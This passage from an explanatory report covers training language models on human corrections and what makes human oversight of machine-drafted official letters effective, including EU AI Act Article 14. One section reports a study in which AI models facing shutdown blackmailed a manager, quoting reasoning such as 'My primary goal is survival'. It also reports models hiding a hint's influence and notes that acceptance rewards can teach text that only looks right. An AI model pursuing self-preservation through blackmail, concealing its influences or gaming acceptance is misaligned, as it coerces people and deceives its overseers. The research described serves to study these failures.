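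Masking doesn't solve everything, because DPO controls only the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose "thirty months" falls from 0.70 to 0.28 and "eighteen months" from 0.20 to 0.02. The ratio is now 14 to 1, as in Model A, so the masked loss is also the same. But the model now writes something else 70% of the time. Researchers call this drop in the preferred text's probability "likelihood displacement". It is a known risk when two texts are nearly identical, as they are after a small correction.

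### Does feedback on spans work better?

A marked span gives the developer more information than a vote for one whole answer over another. Two studies tested whether the extra information produces better models.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people identify three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate scoring model for each kind, then used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's combined score. For comparison, they trained another model on people's preferences between whole answers. Collecting either kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

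The model trained on marked faults made fewer errors of every kind, but its overall advantage was small. Judges preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. If they judged the same 200 questions as in the rest of the evaluation, that is about 61 answers to 49, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer in the scoring models. The one for factual errors classified 78% of sentences correctly, while the one for general preferences picked the better of two answers only 57% of the time. The tasks differ, but people seem to judge more consistently when they judge one specific thing.

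CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used a method closer to the correction loop. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy". The same model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, so an answer with five disliked spans produced five pairs.

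The researchers trained the model on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare the results. They converted these judgements into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Preferences between two whole answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with one span rewritten | 1525 |
| Original answer and a version with every span rewritten | 1612 |
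| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The model trained on step-by-step pairs scored 169 points higher than the one trained on whole-answer preferences, which means that people would choose its answer about 73% of the time. Marking spans and reasons as well as choosing the better answer took only 9% longer than choosing alone. The gain is worth the extra time, though the 169-point gap is only just statistically significant. The difference between the last two rows isn't significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting and little from the individual steps.

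Ordinary DPO sometimes failed badly on the step-by-step pairs, and a variant designed for similar texts gave the best results. The researchers also warn that a halfway version may be worse than the original because its style or aims can be inconsistent. Nobody checked each rewrite before the model learned from it, whereas in a span tool a person at least has to accept the replacement.

### Is the edited text a good example?

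*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a developer can use people's edits to train a model. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the original, or to produce text that needs less editing. The researchers analysed all three mathematically and tested the first two.

The choice between imitation and preference training depends on how thoroughly people edit. Imitation works well if the edited text is close to ideal. If people fix one problem and leave four, imitation teaches the model to reproduce those four. Preference training requires only that the edited text be better than the original, which can be true of a partial edit too.

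In the test, a language model simulated a user with hidden preferences. A thorough user edited for every preference, while a partial user picked only some of them each time. Llama 3.1 8B learned from 20,000 edited summaries, then wrote new ones for the thorough user. The table shows how much editing the new summaries still needed, as a share of their length.

| Training method | Learned from thorough edits | Learned from partial edits |
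|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation nearly halved the editing when the example edits were thorough but achieved almost nothing when they were partial. DPO did better with partial edits, but thorough ones left the model worse than no training. This may be partly because DPO tended to make the model repeat itself until it ran out of space, and the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the two methods was by far the best approach for summaries. For emails, the combination was no better than DPO, and it was clearly worse with partial edits.

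The researchers also tried keeping several trained models and using software that learned from the user's edits which one to use. This was rarely the best option, but it had the smallest worst-case loss. It seems sensible for a real product, because developers can't know in advance how carefully people will edit. A test with real people is still needed because, unlike the simulated user, they can get bored or overlook a preference they meant to apply.

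### What developers can't learn from a correction

A correction shows that someone preferred one piece of text to another. It's tempting to read more into it.

People don't necessarily approve of the text they leave unmarked. They may have missed an error, as professional translators often did in Sarti and colleagues' trial. A model that imitates the finished text learns those errors as if they were correct. Preference pairs are safer because an unmarked error in the prefix appears in both versions and cancels out. Even careful readers may leave problems unmarked. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study almost never marked exactly the same spans, and the researchers think many would have endorsed marks they hadn't made themselves.

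A reader may accept a replacement only because it is good enough. If all three options for the sentence about residents leave out the objections to the barrier, the reader's choice produces a pair in which the preferred sentence is slanted but calmer. The model learns to be calmer, but not that the objections were missing.

The reason for a correction is often unclear too. A model could learn to copy figures more carefully if it saw enough pairs in which the accepted figure matches the source and the rejected one doesn't. From the barrier summary alone, it could just as well learn that building projects take thirty months. The reasons users tick or the instructions they type would help if the tool stored them with the pair.

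The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Turning a paragraph into bullet points may change fifty words, while correcting the duration changes one. Training a model to reduce the amount of editing would therefore give more weight to the bullet points than to the correct duration.

The most serious problem is that a model trained to win acceptance may learn to write text that only looks right. As an example with invented figures, suppose that readers check a fraction q of replacements against the source and reject any that are wrong. Of the remaining replacements, they accept 90% of those that read smoothly and 70% of those that read awkwardly. They then accept an awkward but correct replacement 70% of the time and a smooth but wrong one 0.9 × (1 − q) of the time, so the wrong one is accepted more often whenever q is below about 22%. Many people probably check less often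 than that.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Misra and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because their simulated users judged each text against preferences they already knew. In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the score for factual accuracy from training. The share of passages that their software rated as relevant rose from 52% to 72%, but the share of sentences it rated as factually sound fell from 83% to 64%. A developer who rewards acceptance should therefore also check a sample of accepted replacements for accuracy and include the results in the reward.

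### Correcting the model's reasoning or plan

Correcting text that guides what the model does next can change its behaviour without any training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents often write a plan before they act. Some products show the plan and let the user change it before the agent starts.

As with the outlines in TreeWriter, correcting one figure in the plan can fix every sentence that depends on it, but the model may not follow the edited plan.

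In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much the written reasoning matters. They gave four reasoning models a fictional job as a company's email assistant. The emails revealed that the company was about to wipe the assistant and that the manager in charge was having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed the manager. For 20 such cases from each model, the researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times.

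A removed idea often came back later in different words, so the researchers kept removing it until it stopped coming back, and counted the attempts. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them completely had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader would probably have marked them as the most alarming part. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more influence on the decision.

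The researchers also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand. For others, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, but the model's own sentences had a much larger effect and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

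The immediate response predicted this difference poorly. The table shows how the text just after the inserted sentence changed, alongside results for mathematics problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: changed direction | Maths: ignored | Maths: changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Written by the model | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

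In the blackmail cases, handwritten sentences changed the direction of the next few words almost as often as the model's own did, yet the final decision usually stayed the same. Someone who edits a model's reasoning and sees the next few words change therefore can't assume that the outcome will change too. In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than its own, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context.

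These results suggest that regenerating a span could suit reasoning better than typing a correction, at least for decisions, because the model writes the replacements and the person only chooses among them. The later reasoning may still depend on the old step, so the tool should discard everything after the correction and have the model continue from there, as the early translation systems did.

Sometimes the reasoning has no single faulty step to mark. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, copied the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The model reached the wrong answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually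 gradual. The hint had slightly influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is rethinking, appeared 30% less often with a hint. Regenerating one sentence of this reasoning would probably help little, because the hint would still be in the prompt when the model wrote the replacement.

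## When does the power to correct a passage amount to oversight?

An official who can regenerate any passage of a machine-drafted letter controls its wording. To oversee the system that wrote it, the official also needs a realistic chance of noticing errors and a way to act when the problem is more than the wording. Tools for regenerating passages offer little help with either, so the workplace has to provide most of both.

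### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a response.
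- Self-control: the person can decide on any available action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests proper weight.

A span tool clearly gives the official causal power over the text. But regenerating passages won't fix a letter that is wrong as a whole, such as a well-written refusal to someone who qualifies for help, so the official must be able to discard the draft. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, like a broken stop button. Three replacements that all repeat the same fault are close to a pseudo-option, although the official can still type a correction.

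The official can also change only the document, because corrections don't normally reach the model. For a tool that assesses university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think the person overseeing it might have enough power if they can overrule the system and forward problems to its provider. A typical span tool lets the person overrule the system but gives them no way to report problems to the provider.

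Epistemic access depends mostly on the workplace, which has to provide the source file and someone who knows the subject well enough for the task. Even good access doesn't guarantee success. Professional translators with the original text beside them corrected fewer than half of the planted errors.

Sterz and colleagues consider self-control lost when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, so the official may lack it even though nobody forces them to click "accept". Their example is watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, and reading sixty similar letters a day may not be much better. Varied work and a lower quota would help more than any feature of the tool.

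Software cannot give an overseer fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could help. Often the job itself creates the conflict. For example, an official may have to clear the day's letters and look for reasons to hold them back in the same limited time.

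Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility by the first three conditions taken together. On their account, an official who had no way to learn the facts isn't responsible for missing an error, even if the letter carries the official's signature. All four conditions are matters of degree, and the researchers deliberately leave open how much is enough, so someone still has to decide that for each kind of letter.

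### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the "deployer", the Act's term for the organisation using it.

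The article lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the person must be able to do | What a replace-this-passage function contributes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Nothing directly, though a record of corrections could reveal patterns |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing, and fluent replacements may encourage it |
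| Interpret the output correctly | Little, because the person needs the source to judge whether the text is true |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | A way to override one passage, and to reverse a change if the tool has undo |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Nothing, since the system can go on to write the next letter |

So a span tool mainly serves part of the fourth item. A button that discards the whole draft would cover more of it.

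Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection and point out that it never mentions the system's input. This gap is serious for machine-drafted letters, where the input is the case file. Even an official who fully understands the model's limits can't check a date without that file.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance). Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 14 doesn't require a second person to check letters.

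### When the duty applies, and to which systems

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and set these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act.
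- 2 August 2028 for systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Public offices could therefore use a letter-drafting system that reaches the market in autumn 2027 for almost three years before it has to meet Article 14.

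Most writing tools won't be high-risk. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. A tool that drafts those decisions could be high-risk, while one that only writes up a decision an official has already made might fall under an exception.

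General chatbots are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. An agency that repurposes a general chatbot for a high-risk use may also take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

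Adding a person who corrects passages won't take a system out of the high-risk category. The draft guidelines make no exception for systems whose output a person checks, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

### How a human check can make things worse

Critics object that a human check can protect the system more than the people it affects. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen relied on human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

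According to Green, when people distrust an algorithm because it makes mistakes or ignores individual circumstances, agencies promise that a person will check its decisions. But most research suggests that people check badly, accepting wrong advice and overriding good advice. The mistakes remain, and the promise of a check makes the algorithm easier to defend. Green argues that if an agency wouldn't trust a system without frequent human overrides, it should improve the system or stop using it.

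The Austrian employment service, for example, publicly praised its job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

An agency can defend its use of a text-generating system more convincingly when officials can regenerate any passage, because it can claim that an official controls every sentence. Even perfect corrections wouldn't help if the agency shouldn't be using the system at all. Officials could remove every factual error from letters that enforce an unjust policy, and this might make the policy harder to challenge.

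*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) looks at who is blamed when a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news reports mostly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them leaves out the people who designed the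 control room and ran the plant.

An official with a span tool could end up in the same position. Suppose the official has no case file, regenerates a clumsy opening, and then approves a letter with the wrong appeal deadline. The log would record the change and the approval but not the missing file, so an investigator may conclude that the official read the rest of the letter and thought it was fine.

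People in this position may not feel in control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show how an employer or a court would judge them.

### When a human check does give control

A good reply to the critics is that some people who check drafts do control what goes out, because they read closely, know the rules, have the file and can discard the whole letter. Green acknowledges some evidence for this. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored the risk to children.

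Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can verify when making the decision. A letter should be easier to check, at least for plain facts such as an appeal deadline, because an official can look them up.

This reply is right about a well-placed reader, but an office can't assume its staff are well placed. It also doesn't address the objection to unjust systems. The two sides are closer than they look, though, because Green doesn't want algorithms to run without people. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm, show by experiment that the planned human check works, and get public approval. Given how many errors trained reviewers miss, it seems fair to make the agency prove its case.

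### An official with sixty letters a day

Suppose an official approves 60 machine-drafted letters in a seven-hour day and may regenerate any passage. That allows an average of seven minutes per letter. The table shows how the official might use those minutes, with invented but reasonable times.

| Step | With the case file | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file and finding the relevant pages | 60 s | – |
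| Reading a 400-word letter at 240 words a minute | 100 s | 100 s |
| Checking 12 facts at 10 seconds each | 120 s | – |
| Looking for important omissions | 90 s | – |
| Regenerating one passage and reading the result | 40 s | 40 s |
| Total | 410 s | 140 s |

A full check takes 6 minutes 50 seconds, so the quota is just about possible if the official does nothing else all day. An hour for breaks, calls and meetings reduces the time for each letter to six minutes, which is 50 seconds too short. The official will probably skip the search for omissions first, because nothing on the screen shows that it was skipped.

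Without the file, the official needs only 2 minutes 20 seconds per letter and could finish before lunch. The spare time is of little use, because rereading a consistent letter will not reveal a wrong date. The tool works as before, but the official can now correct only faults visible in the letter itself.

Suppose one letter in 20 contains a serious error, which makes three a day. If the official catches 60% of these with the file and 10% without it, 1.2 faulty letters go out per day in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Over 220 working days, that is 264 compared with 594.

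Suppose the official has the file, but managers judge staff by the number of letters they approve. Discarding a bad draft and writing a new letter might take 15 minutes, about the time allowed for two other letters. Sterz and colleagues would still count this as a real option, though an unattractive one. A colleague who spends 100 seconds reading each letter once and approving it could get through 252 in the same seven hours. If nobody measures errors, that colleague looks four times as productive, so the official has a good reason not to use the tool's functions even though they are all still available.

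### What an office should be able to demonstrate

The four conditions and the example suggest six requirements, each of which an office can test.

| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-error audits | Put known errors into drafts and count the corrections | Staff miss more than the agreed limit |
| Access to sources | Ask staff to find the evidence for facts in real letters | They can't find it, or it takes too long to do routinely |
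| Time to read | Time a full check and calculate the quota from it | Staff approve letters faster than anyone could read them |
| Right to discard | Include drafts that reach the wrong decision in the audit | Staff improve the wording and approve the wrong decision |
| Records of changes | Reconstruct how an old letter came about | Nobody can tell what the model wrote and what the official changed |
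| Route for reporting faults | Report a known fault and follow what happens | Nobody responsible for the model responds |

The audits matter most because they measure whether the other arrangements work. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong facts, and the audits should take place at the normal pace of work. The software also has to hold back any letter with a planted error that the official has missed.

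An office learns very little from a small audit. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. A team of ten officials who each approve 1,200 letters a month would reach 100 planted errors in a month if one letter in every 120 contained one. The result would measure the team's performance, but the office shouldn't use it to rank individuals, because each would see only ten planted errors.

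At 410 seconds per letter, an official with six hours available can fully check 52 letters a day, which sets the quota. An office that wants 60 needs to add staff, make the file quicker to search or openly accept a less thorough check.

Sterz and colleagues warn that people may avoid overruling a system if they have to file a report each time. The software should therefore save changes automatically. It should also record whether the official could open the case file and how many letters were due that day, so that an investigator could see what the official had a fair chance of noticing. This would give some protection against the misplaced blame that Elish describes.

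The last requirement deals with faults that no single official can fix. Suppose 50 of the team's 600 letters each day give the wrong appeal deadline. If officials catch 60% of these errors, they correct 30 letters and miss 20, so 100 people receive the wrong deadline in a five-day week. Each official sees only about five of these letters a day and may treat them as ordinary slips. If someone reviews the team's corrections together, the pattern should be obvious on the first day. That person needs a contact who can fix the model or its instructions, and the authority to stop the model drafting letters until the fault is fixed.
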